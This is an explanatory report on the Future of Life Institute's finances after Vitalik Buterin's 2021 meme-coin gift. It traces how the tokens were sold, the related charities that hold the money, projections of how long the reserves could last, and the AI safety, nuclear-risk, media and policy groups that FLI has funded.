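# The Future of Life Institute's Buterin gift as a second funding base for AI safety advocacy

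## What is the Future of Life Institute, and why does it matter who funds AI safety groups?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that makes grants and runs campaigns on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University. It stayed small until 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens of a meme coin (a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke), which FLI sold for roughly half a billion dollars.

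AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, through both technical research and politics. Many of its organisations depend on grants, and Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic source of that money. Buterin's gift made FLI one of the few groups in the field that could fund others and run their own campaigns without asking Coefficient Giving for money.

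### A small charity and its first patrons

The founders still hold every seat on the board. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists Aguirre as president and chief executive, Tegmark as chair, Chita-Tegmark as secretary, and Tallinn and Krakovna as members. According to FLI's *Finances* page, staff develop policy positions and the board makes sure they fit the institute's mission. Tallinn has also given FLI money, so one donor has a vote on the board. FLI says he votes as one of five, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other members.

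At first, volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran FLI, according to its *About us* page. Its tax returns list no salaries before 2021. The figures below come from *Future Of Life Institute*, an entry in ProPublica's database of charity tax returns.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
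| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

FLI's revenue over the seven years totaled about $13.5 million. In 2020, its annual revenue fell to a fifth of the previous year's. Its reserves would have covered about five years of spending at that level, so it was not in danger of closing, but it was in no position to fund other groups.

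Elon Musk paid for most of FLI's first big project. In January 2015, FLI published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Researchers from the leading AI companies signed it, and Musk pledged $10 million (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). When FLI then asked for research proposals, nearly 300 applicants replied, and it picked 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The projects ranged from software that learns human preferences by watching behaviour to a study of human control over autonomous weapons. One award of £1 million went to two institutes at Oxford and Cambridge (University of Oxford, 2015, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*).

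Musk's terms limited the first round to $6 million of the pledge, at $2 million a year for three years, so the round could hardly spend its whole budget if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. This account comes from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Open Philanthropy decided that the round had more good proposals than money and added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total.

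Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed what its contribution had changed. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff before the extra money came, though FLI's panel might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. The contribution also gave Open Philanthropy a say in selection. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff thought their effect on the wider benefits, such as making safety research respectable among academics, was probably small, because the programme would have gone ahead without them.

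This is a modest precedent for what a second funder does, though the roles were reversed, with Musk as the main funder and Open Philanthropy as the second. Open Philanthropy's money changed perhaps a fifth of the project list and left the character of the programme much the same.

Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant funder, gave FLI four general-support grants of $100,000 to $250,000 each from 2016 to 2019. Together with its 2015 grant, these totalled about $1.7 million, or an eighth of FLI's reported revenue up to 2020, so FLI does not seem to have needed Open Philanthropy's money to survive.

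FLI accepts no donations from companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it now names Musk's SpaceXAI as an example. Still, its association with Musk has persisted. In March 2023, two years after Buterin's much larger gift, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* still described the Musk Foundation as a major donor.

### The tax and funding terms

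Section 501(c) of the US tax code defines more than two dozen kinds of non-profit, including 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organisations. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates for office. Lobbying means trying to influence particular legislation, so a charity can publish research or argue in public about a subject without this counting towards its limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby as much as it likes and need not name its donors publicly, but those donors get no charitable deduction. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page states that FLI is a 501(c)(3), so FLI may not spend a large gift on supporting or opposing candidates.

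Form 990 is the annual return in which a US charity publishes its income, spending, assets and grants. Very small groups file a shorter version. FLI's returns are the best public record of its money, but each covers one legal entity for one year, so tracing money that moves between entities may require more than one return.

An endowment is money that an organisation keeps invested to pay for future work. A large enough endowment lets an organisation plan for years without raising funds, which is why FLI describes the endowed part of Buterin's gift as a guarantee of its independence. Buterin also placed no legal restrictions on how the gift is used, so FLI may change its plans without his consent. Musk's 2015 gift, by contrast, was restricted, with a cap and yearly instalments.

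A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The sponsor legally owns the money donated to it, but the donor can recommend grants from the account, sometimes many years later. Because the balance appears in the sponsor's accounts rather than the donor's, a charity that moves money into such a fund will look much poorer on its own Form 990 than it is in practice.

### Why dependence on one funder is a political weakness

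Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and that supplied many of the early funders and staff of AI safety groups. When one couple pays for much of a field, opponents can portray all of its organisations as a single network centred on a billionaire.

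In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Bordelon also described Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks that advise Congress and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Critics told him that the network was steering lawmakers towards speculative dangers and licensing rules that would protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy replied that it took no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and that it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe.

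The criticism holds even if nobody coordinated anything. Two of the think tanks in the story, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, insisted that funders had no influence on their conclusions, and they may well have been right. But a funder chooses whom to fund. If a Senate aide hears the same warning from a think tank, a university centre and a fellow in a nearby office, and one donor picked all of them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Shared funding is still a poor reason to call anyone insincere, since such a donor would look for people who already worry about AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who thinks that present harms deserve more attention, complained to Politico that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology". A second funder with different tastes would be one way to address her complaint.

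Outlets with little in common retold the story. Fortune (2023) wrote about covert influence. The economics blog Naked Capitalism ran *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), and the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder "left-wing billionaire-backed". People who distrust billionaires could object to Moskovitz's wealth, and conservatives could object to his politics.

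By September 2026 the US government was attacking effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpreted such attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. The movement was a convenient target because it was associated with "doomers", a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. FLI says that it has no affiliation with effective altruism, but the two were closer in FLI's early days. Open Philanthropy's staff counted eight of the 2015 grants as going to people or organisations inside the movement.

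Depending on a few like-minded funders can also affect what groups say. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015 that FLI was both its partner in judging proposals, with reason to point out weak ones, and a fundraiser, with reason to make everything look good. It felt that FLI had not drawn its attention to certain problems. In the same document it listed a reservation about the whole field, that work on AI risk might provoke "counterproductive regulation", although on balance it expected its grant to make this less likely. That is a reasonable concern for a funder, but if nearly all the money comes from people who share it, a group that wants strict laws has a motive to ask for milder ones, even if nobody tells it to. It is hard to say how often this has happened, because groups rarely announce the demands they decided not to make.

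### Two claims about the second patron

One view is that Buterin's gift helped with these weaknesses because a second large patron widened the political range of AI safety advocacy. The opposing view is that the gift only gave critics another billionaire to name.

| | If the gift widened the range | If it only added a name |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets funded | Groups that Coefficient Giving had passed over or would not support | Mostly the same groups, now with two donors |
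| What positions groups take | FLI and its grantees make demands that the rest of the field avoids | Their demands match the rest of the field's, or FLI would have made them anyway |
| Who listens | Politicians and organisations with no link to effective altruism, on the right as well as the left | The usual circle, plus allies whom public alarm about AI would have brought in regardless |
| Whom critics name | Critics have to treat FLI as a separate actor | Critics put Buterin next to Moskovitz and keep the picture of one network |

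The last row is the weakest test. Critics name donors whatever the donors do, so an attack that names Buterin is compatible with both claims. The sceptical claim depends on the word "only", so most of the evidence has to come from the rows about grants, demands and allies.

Even there, cause is difficult to establish. FLI campaigned publicly before it received the gift. In 2017, a year in which it took in $2.3 million, it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons. The gift therefore cannot explain why FLI seeks publicity, though it could explain the scale of its campaigns. Public opinion has also shifted for reasons other than FLI's work. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and a politician who sees that result may meet with FLI regardless of who funds it.

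Buterin's gift gave a field that relied on one rich couple a second funding base, but that base also depends on one rich person. The gift differs from a yearly grant mainly because Buterin handed over the money all at once and without conditions, so he cannot threaten to withhold the next instalment. Whether that makes FLI independent of him depends partly on the law and partly on how both sides have behaved since.

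## How much money did the 2021 gift produce, and where is it held?

FLI raised about $540 million by selling Buterin's tokens, more than 20 times what he had expected. In 2022 it lost $150.8 million on investments and moved nearly everything that remained to other organisations. The largest traceable share went to the Lightcone Foundation, a charity whose board in 2022 consisted of four of FLI's five directors.

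### How the tokens became dollars

In August 2020, an anonymous developer known as Ryoshi created Shiba Inu (SHIB) and sent half of the supply to Buterin, who had not asked for it. The aim was to promote the coin, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. Ryoshi presented the risk that Buterin might sell as a strength, writing that "There is no greatness without vulnerability" (quoted in McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*). While Buterin left his tokens untouched, trading in only the other half of the supply set the price.

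A craze for meme coins then lifted the paper value of Buterin's holding above $1 billion. He sold some of the tokens and gave large blocks to FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India. In May 2021 he announced that he had sent CryptoRelief more than 50 trillion SHIB and other meme tokens, worth an estimated $1.2 billion.

That estimate multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, which is only what somebody paid for a small amount. A large seller uses up the best offers and then has to accept worse ones. The effect is easiest to calculate for an automated pool, a common way to trade meme coins, in which a program holds two currencies and sets the price by a formula. The formula usually keeps the product of the two balances constant. If a pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars' worth of ether (Ethereum's own currency), someone who sells *q* tokens receives ether worth *yq*/(*x*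 + *q*) dollars, ignoring fees.

Suppose a pool holds $10 million in ether and SHIB worth $10 million at the quoted price. Someone who sells the pool SHIB worth $100 million at that price will receive 10 × 100 / (10 + 100), or about $9.1 million. The seller can't get more than $10 million, however many tokens they sell, until new buyers add money. SHIB also traded on ordinary exchanges, where people post offers to buy, but a large seller can exhaust those offers too.

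SHIB's price fell 33% after Buterin's announcement, while CryptoRelief was still working out how to sell its share. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the fund should sell slowly. Buterin took a similar view of FLI's share and expected it to bring in only $10–25 million.

FLI did far better. It valued the gift at $665.8 million on receipt, and its 2021 return shows a net loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. If the whole loss came from the tokens, FLI received about $542 million for them, or 81% of their value on receipt. The return gives only the net result, not which exchanges FLI used or how quickly it sold. The result shows that buyers were willing to spend far more on SHIB than Buterin had assumed.

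Buterin believed he was giving a small charity perhaps ten years of its usual spending. Whatever he thought of FLI's plans in 2021, he did not knowingly make it one of the best-funded organisations in AI safety.

### Why FLI never had $665.8 million to spend

The "$665.8 million endowment" often attributed to FLI was the value of the donated tokens on the day they arrived. FLI's accounts show how much of that value became usable money. In the table below, the 2021 figures come from ProPublica, the 2022 figures from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, and the 2023 and 2024 figures from its *Audited Financial Statements*.

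| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets at start of year | 2.4 | 537.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Contributions | 670.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 21.1 |
| Interest and dividends | 2.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gains or losses on assets | −123.6 | −150.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Other changes | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spending, including grants | −16.1 | −379.0 | −16.3 | −17.4 |
| Net assets at end of year | 537.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

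Some columns differ from their totals by $0.1 million because of rounding. The "other changes" for 2021 are the remainder after the return's other lines are counted.

FLI lost $150.8 million on investments in 2022, or 28% of what it had at the start of the year. About $90.0 million of the loss came from assets it sold, and the rest from falls in the value of assets it still held. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 19% that year. FLI had probably taken more risk than an investor in an ordinary index fund, though its statements do not itemise the losses.

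The losses of 2021 and 2022 totalled $274.4 million, or 41% of the gift's value when FLI received it. In 2022 FLI earned $4.4 million in interest and dividends and spent $6.3 million on its own programmes and administration. This left $384.3 million, of which FLI gave away $372.7 million and kept $11.6 million.

FLI never had $665.8 million to spend, but it has had access to far more than the few million dollars on its recent balance sheets. Its later returns, read alone, make it look as if it had nearly run out of money. At the end of 2023 it had net assets of $1.2 million, less than a month's spending at that year's rate.

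### Where the $372.7 million went

At least half of the $372.7 million that FLI's statements describe as "grants to charitable organizations" went to two new charities that FLI's own directors controlled, so FLI gave less of its fortune to other people's projects than the description suggests.

US charities name the American organisations they fund in Schedule I of Form 990. Kindora, a company that sells fundraising data, has compiled a list of grants from FLI's returns. The list includes $162,587,667 "to establish the Lightcone Foundation" and $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation (FLF). It describes both as related organisations. Kindora gives the wrong years for these grants, so its list is poor evidence by itself, but the recipients' returns confirm both amounts.

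The Lightcone Foundation received $162,587,667 from related organisations in 2022, according to its first return, which the charity database Siviq reproduces. About $112.6 million of this was in publicly traded securities. FLF received $25,025,000 in contributions the same year, according to its first return, also on Siviq. FLF spent nothing in 2022 and kept almost all of the money in savings.

The two grants add up to $187.6 million, which leaves $185.1 million of the $372.7 million. Kindora lists a few smaller grants that may also date from 2022, including two to the Improve the News Foundation, another related charity. These would account for only about $5 million more.

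The rest may have gone abroad. Kindora's list contains only US recipients, and charities report foreign grants separately in Schedule F, which gives the region but not the recipient's name. Lightcone's return lists a related organisation in Geneva, Future of Life Institute Europe, whose main activity is grantmaking. It is the obvious candidate for a large foreign transfer, but the listing does not prove that it received any money.

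### Who controls the related organisations

| Organisation | Money with a clear trail | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | $5.1 million in net assets at the end of 2024 | Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn and Krakovna |
| Lightcone Foundation | $162.6 million received in 2022 | Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn |
| FLF | $25.0 million received in 2022 | The same four people as Lightcone |
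| Donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10 million received from Lightcone in 2022 | The community foundation owns the money and Lightcone recommends grants |
| Future of Life Institute Europe | None | FLI, FLF and Lightcone, according to Lightcone's return |

According to the 2022 returns of Lightcone and FLF, Krakovna is the only FLI director who sat on neither board. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, who are married, held two of the four votes on each. Buterin had no seat on either board, which is consistent with FLI's statement that he has no role in its decisions.

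Lightcone had no employees in 2022. Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark each reported working one hour a week for it, and Tallinn reported a tenth of an hour. Lightcone is best understood as a place to keep and invest money. At the end of 2022 it held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in shares of private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and $100 in cash.

In their returns, Lightcone counted one of their four shared directors as independent, while FLF counted all four. FLI was paying three of them at the time, and a director paid by a related charity normally doesn't count as independent, so Lightcone's count seems more accurate. Neither board had anyone from outside FLI who might have questioned a transfer.

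Lightcone and FLI are both "supporting organisations", charities that get their tax status from their relationship with another charity, in this case FLF. In its 2024 return, also on Siviq, FLI describes its mission as supporting FLF and counts all $17.4 million of its spending as support for it. The structure is unusual in that FLI, a well-known campaign group, formally serves a little-known foundation that had spent nothing by the end of 2022.

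Tax law is a likely explanation. A US charity normally has to show that about a third of its support comes from a broad public, and each private donor's gifts count only up to 2% of the total. On FLF's first return, only $500,718 of its $25.0 million, or 2%, counted as public support. A charity that fails the test usually becomes a private foundation, which must pay out about 5% of its investments each year and faces penalty taxes if it lobbies. Because Buterin's gift was so large and came from a single donor, it could easily have made FLI a private foundation.

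Supporting organisations do not have to pass this test. FLF does, but the law exempts new charities for their first five years, and FLF's exemption lasts until the end of 2026. After that, FLF will need broader support or another basis for its status. Many charities use supporting organisations to hold their investments, so none of this suggests wrongdoing.

Some of the money is harder to trace. In 2022 Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large California charity that sponsors such funds. Lightcone wrote in its return that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money. FLI had apparently made a similar $10 million payment in 2021, and Lightcone later sent the community foundation another $8.5 million and $2.25 million. The descriptions of these payments are nearly identical. If they all went into donor-advised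 funds, the total is about $30.8 million. The community foundation reports its donor-advised funds together, so its return would not show how much of this money remains.

### How the reserve pays FLI's bills

FLI now gets most of its income from the organisation it gave the money to. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants from Lightcone to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, but again gives the wrong years. FLI's audited accounts show donated investments of exactly these amounts in 2023 and 2024 respectively. The 2024 grant made up 99.6% of FLI's contributions that year, and all other donors together gave $86,620.

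Lightcone sends FLI securities, which FLI sells when it needs cash. FLI sold $18.6 million of investments in 2024 and ended the year with only $440,000 in cash. It can operate with so little cash because its directors also control Lightcone's next transfer.

Transfers between related organisations can also inflate the totals. Kindora's list includes a second grant, of $6.5 million, from FLI to Lightcone. It does not appear among Lightcone's receipts for 2022 or FLI's grants for 2024, so it must belong to 2023. FLI therefore gave Lightcone $6.5 million that year and received $4.25 million from it. FLI reported spending $16.3 million in 2023, but only about $9.8 million of that went outside the group of related organisations, or less if FLI made other grants within it.

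Some costs have moved out of FLI's accounts. FLI paid Tegmark $466,421 in 2022. In 2024 it paid him nothing, while a related organisation paid him $457,840. FLI's return discloses that payment but does not count it as FLI's spending.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports spending $46.2 million in 2025, 2.7 times its 2024 total. Grants to other organisations made up $26.7 million of this. Contractors and professional fees cost $6.5 million, media and outreach $5.8 million, staff $5.0 million, and travel, events and office expenses the remaining $2.2 million. FLI writes that it did limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the gap with "funds functioning as an endowment".

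FLI's own net assets at the start of 2025 were $5.1 million. Even if it had spent all of that, it would have needed another $41 million to cover its spending. Because FLI raised so little from fundraising, most of that $41 million must have come from related organisations. Lightcone is the most likely source, since it had supplied almost all of FLI's income the year before.

An earlier version of the same page described the source of FLI's money in 2024 as "our endowment". The newer phrase is more precise. A true endowment is a gift that the donor requires the charity to preserve, often forever. Funds that function as an endowment are money that the board has chosen to invest for the long term but is free to spend. Buterin's gift was unconditional, so it did not create an endowment in the strict sense.

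FLI's tax return also suggests that "endowment" is a loose label. Form 990 includes a question about whether a charity holds an endowment, directly or through a related organisation, including funds that its own board has set aside. FLI answered no for 2024, and Lightcone answered no for 2022. Both may have read the question narrowly, but their answers are consistent with the other evidence that nothing obliges the directors to make the money last. The directors could spend it over 30 years, or spend most of it in the next three if they think the important decisions about AI will happen soon.

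### How long could the money last?

Lightcone probably had total assets of $174.4 million at the end of 2024. This is the most recent figure for its wealth, and it comes from Kindora's summary, which doesn't label it. On Kindora's page about FLI, which uses FLI's 2024 accounts, the figure in the same position is total assets.

That is more than the $147.7 million Lightcone held at the end of 2022, even though it gave away $46.0 million over the next two years. After counting the $6.5 million it received from FLI in 2023, Lightcone would have needed about $66 million, or 45% of its holdings at the end of 2022, in investment returns or other income to reach the new total. A portfolio of mostly shares could have earned that much, because 2023 and 2024 were very good years for US markets. Alternatively, some of the untraced $185.1 million may have passed to Lightcone from another related organisation.

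A low estimate of FLI's resources at the end of 2024 is about $180 million, which includes only Lightcone's $174.4 million and FLI's own $5.1 million. A high estimate is about $390 million, which adds the $25.0 million that FLF held at the end of 2022 and all $185.1 million of the untraced money. The high estimate assumes that FLF had spent little and that the untraced money was still available to FLI's directors. It would count some money twice if part of the untraced money had already reached Lightcone.

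With no investment return, the money lasts *B*/*S* years, where *B* is the starting balance and *S* is yearly spending. With a yearly return *r* and spending at the end of each year, it lasts −ln(1 − *rB*/*S*) / ln(1 + *r*) years. If the return covers the spending, the money never runs out. The table applies these formulas to FLI's spending in 2025 and 2024, counting from the end of 2024 and assuming no new donations.

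| Starting balance | Yearly spending | No return | 5% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 million | $46.2 million | 3.9 years | 4.4 years |
| $180 million | $17.4 million | 10.3 years | 14.9 years |
| $390 million | $46.2 million | 8.4 years | 11.2 years |
| $390 million | $17.4 million | 22.4 years | Indefinitely |

If FLI keeps spending at its 2025 rate, it will end 2026 with between $88 million and $335 million. The range is wide mainly because of the untraced $185.1 million; the assumed investment return matters much less. At that rate of spending, the money would run out between late 2028 and mid-2029 under the low estimate, or between 2033 and 2036 under the high estimate.

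Lightcone also funds other organizations. Of the $46.0 million it gave away in 2023 and 2024, $25.3 million went to FLI, $10.8 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation, and $1.9 million to two smaller related charities. Lightcone spent $34.1 million in total in one year, probably 2024, which was about $13 million more than it gave FLI that year. If that additional spending continues and FLI keeps spending at its 2025 rate, the money in the low estimate will last little more than three years.

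However, some of FLI's $26.7 million in 2025 grants may have gone to related organisations, as happened in 2022 and 2023. If so, the group as a whole spent less than the $46.2 million suggests, and the money will last longer.

Today's balance cannot be determined from public records. Charities whose financial year ends in December can file as late as the following November, so even a complete set of returns is many months out of date. Returns also give totals only for the last day of the year, and a portfolio like Lightcone's can gain or lose tens of millions of dollars before the next year-end. The exact value of private shares and hedge fund holdings is also unknown until they are sold. Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn could publish one combined balance for all the related organisations, which would be more useful to outsiders than all of the separate returns.

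## Whom has the money supported, and is it an alternative to the larger funders?

At first, FLI spent Buterin's money mostly on the kind of AI safety groups that other funders already supported. By 2025 it was also paying for journalism, film, a faith project in Utah and a family-policy institute. It gave $26.7 million in grants that year, which could keep dozens of small organisations going. But FLI chooses many of its grantees without an open competition. Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board, is also the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the most obvious alternative for a group that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

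### The $25 million programme and the fellowships

In June 2021, weeks after the gift, the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million programme to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The sum was about 5% of what FLI raised from the tokens. The programme covered direct work on the risks, such as making AI systems act in people's interests. It also covered preventing nuclear war and other disasters that wreck cooperation between countries, supporting institutions that improve cooperation, and developing hopeful visions of the future. This remit is broad enough to include almost anything FLI has funded since.

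FLI planned "Shiba Inu Grants" for projects and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" for people. None of its current programmes uses the Shiba Inu name. In the announcement, FLI introduced Buterin as a "philanthropic supporter of effective altruism", so it did not at first present the gift as money from outside that movement.

The fellowships have lasted, and a doctoral fellow gets tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. If the research money renews each year, one student can cost FLI $250,000 over five years, before tuition. Students who have already started a doctorate qualify only if they would otherwise lack funding for this research, so FLI's money probably rarely replaces other funding for them.

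FLI's fellowship classes are small. In 2023 it chose three doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025). In 2024 it added a doctoral fellowship in US–China AI governance.

### Calls for proposals

FLI also holds open competitions on subjects it picks. The first large one after the gift concerned the effects of nuclear war. FLI's *Nuclear War Research* page lists at least $3 million in total funding for projects lasting up to three years. Applicants sent letters of intent by November 2022. A panel assembled by FLI screened the letters, and outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence and ranked them by expected scientific impact per dollar. FLI expected typical awards of $100,000 to $500,000, and overheads could not exceed 15% of a project's direct costs.

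Ten projects won grants. Several model how cities burn, how far the smoke rises and what it does to crops and the ozone layer. One team had estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, mostly through famine. It had used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and FLI's money lets it repeat the work with several climate and crop models. Another team is simulating similar wars with a more detailed climate model to see whether the earlier results hold up. FLI funded these real tests of nuclear winter theory only months after giving its annual award to the theory's discoverers.

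Two smaller calls followed in 2024. The first was for papers on how AI might affect the UN's development goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the call drew more than 100 submissions, most from the Global South, and FLI gave ten applicants $15,000 each. The second was for designs of global institutions to govern advanced AI. FLI chose six, including a "CERN for AI" (after the European physics laboratory) and a global agency for artificial general intelligence. The grants from both calls paid for papers and could not have sustained an organisation.

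Later in 2024 FLI offered up to $4 million for projects to counter the concentration of power through AI. It picked 13, ranging from technical tools to investigative journalism, according to FLI's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. Recipients include the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The largest award, $1,661,750, went to OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The money is for a prototype that would let news organisations and research institutions keep control of their data and collect a payment each time an AI company queries it (FLI, *OpenMined Foundation*). If FLI stayed within its $4 million budget, the other 12 projects averaged less than $200,000.

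A call for proposals on "multistakeholder engagement", which closed in February 2025, was easier to enter than the nuclear competition. Applicants needed three 200-word statements, on the project, its impact and their record, and FLI promised an answer within three weeks, according to Granted AI, a grant-search service. People without a non-profit employer could apply through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for others.

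### Who received the institutional grants?

Besides its calls, FLI makes grants directly to organisations. It does not accept unsolicited requests for these grants, according to Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work*, so its staff have to know about a group before they can fund it.

In 2023 FLI listed 16 such grants, worth $8.6 million. The grouping below is approximate because some recipients do more than one kind of work.

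| Kind of work, 2023 | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | FAR AI, Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Ought, Center for AI Safety | $4.62 million | 54% |
| Policy research, training and advocacy | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, University of California at Berkeley, Center for Humane Technology, The Future Society, Oxford China Policy Lab | $2.49 million | 29% |
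| Forecasting, public participation and long-term futures | AI Objectives Institute, University of Chicago, Foresight Institute, AI Impacts, Collective Intelligence Project | $1.48 million | 17% |

FAR AI, a research organisation, received the most, at $1,858,000. The Alignment Research Center received $1,401,000 for a new team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Half of the $8.6 million was general support, which recipients can spend as they like, including on salaries and rent. The list includes no unions, churches, conservative groups or news organisations.

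By 2024 FLI was funding a different mix. The amounts in the next table cover only US organisations and come from FLI's tax return for that year, as compiled by Grantable, a grant-search company.

| Kind of work, 2024 | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Several projects, through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, Collective Intelligence Project, university research on nuclear war | $2.47 million |
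| Expert associations | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Federation of American Scientists | $2.25 million |
| University research | CAF America (for work on nuclear war), Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $0.98 million |
| Futures, institution design and small awards | Foresight Institute, Longview Philanthropy, Future Coalition, Legal Priorities, Effct | $0.40 million |
| Related organisation | Wise Ancestors | $0.17 million |

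Encode organises young people to press for AI laws. Tarbell pays established journalists to report on AI companies, their lobbying and the harm their products do. The Elders is a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. None of the three does technical research. The laboratories that received more than half of the 2023 money are almost absent from these grants, although one grant of $365,000 supported a technical research centre at Berkeley.

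The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded a wider range of groups in 2025. Its *2025 Grants* page lists eight institutional grants, without amounts. Two paid for media: an investigative project called "Unmasking AI", over which FLI says it has no editorial control, and film and online work by HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company. One supported Organized Intelligence, a faith-based initiative in Utah that discusses the ethical and spiritual side of AI, and another supported "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project at an institute that studies marriage and parenting. The other four went to more familiar recipients: the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and the Foresight Institute, both of which FLI had funded before; the research group CARMA; and the Talos Fellowship, which starts people on careers in European AI policy.

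Half of the grants on the 2025 list were of kinds that did not appear on the 2023 list. This count doesn't measure how much money shifted, because a single research grant may be larger than all four grants of the new kinds. The list also leaves out many of FLI's 2025 grants, which were made through calls for proposals. Other awards on FLI's site look more conventional, such as $350,000 for the *Peace Research and Education Program* and $242,981 for the *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025), a security think tank.

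Labour is the clearest gap, with no union among the institutional grantees for 2023, 2024 or 2025, although FLI has worked with unions on campaigns. The lists also include no organisation that openly identifies with the political left, unless Encode or the Center for Humane Technology counts. The new variety in FLI's institutional grants comes mostly from media, religion and family policy.

### Do the funders support the same groups?

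FLI's 2023 recipients overlap heavily with those of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had already made large grants to Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. FLI's description of Redwood mentions a shared office, Constellation, whose members included people from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also funded some of the smaller recipients. It gave the Legal Priorities Project $170,000, compared with FLI's $15,000, and it gave Longview Philanthropy $74,557 to support one researcher before FLI gave Longview $100,000.

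FLI itself received early grants from Open Philanthropy and, according to the EA Forum's entry on FLI, about $500,000 from SFF. In 2024 FLI also joined an SFF funding round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into AI chips that could prove or enforce compliance with rules on the chips' use. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* mentions the round but gives no figure for FLI's contribution.

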